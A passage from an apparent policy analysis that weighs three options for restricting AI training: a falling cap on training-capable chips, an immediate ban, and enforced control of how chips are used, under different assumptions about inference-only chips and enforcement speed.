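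The falling cap is more attractive to someone who expects good inference-only chips within a year or two, thinks the risk of a breakout before then is low, and is confident that governments will make the last cuts. Someone who expects the chips but doubts that governments will make those cuts should prefer steep early cuts, despite their cost, or a shorter schedule.

If inference-only chips fail their certification tests, the falling cap becomes a slow ban. Users still lose AI services, as they would under an immediate ban, and governments come under pressure to stop lowering the cap while many training-capable chips remain. People who expect inference-only chips to fail should choose between banning training-capable chips immediately and controlling how they are used.

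Control of use depends most on fast enforcement. With 50 million chips in service, a 10^27 FLOP run could take as little as 14 hours, so inspectors would have to prevent it or stop it almost at once. If technical controls can do that, keeping the chips avoids losing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of service. Control of use is also the most natural choice for someone who thinks dangerous training will soon need only a few thousand chips, because no realistic cut in the legal stock would then provide much warning. Governments would need to restrict the research that makes such training possible.
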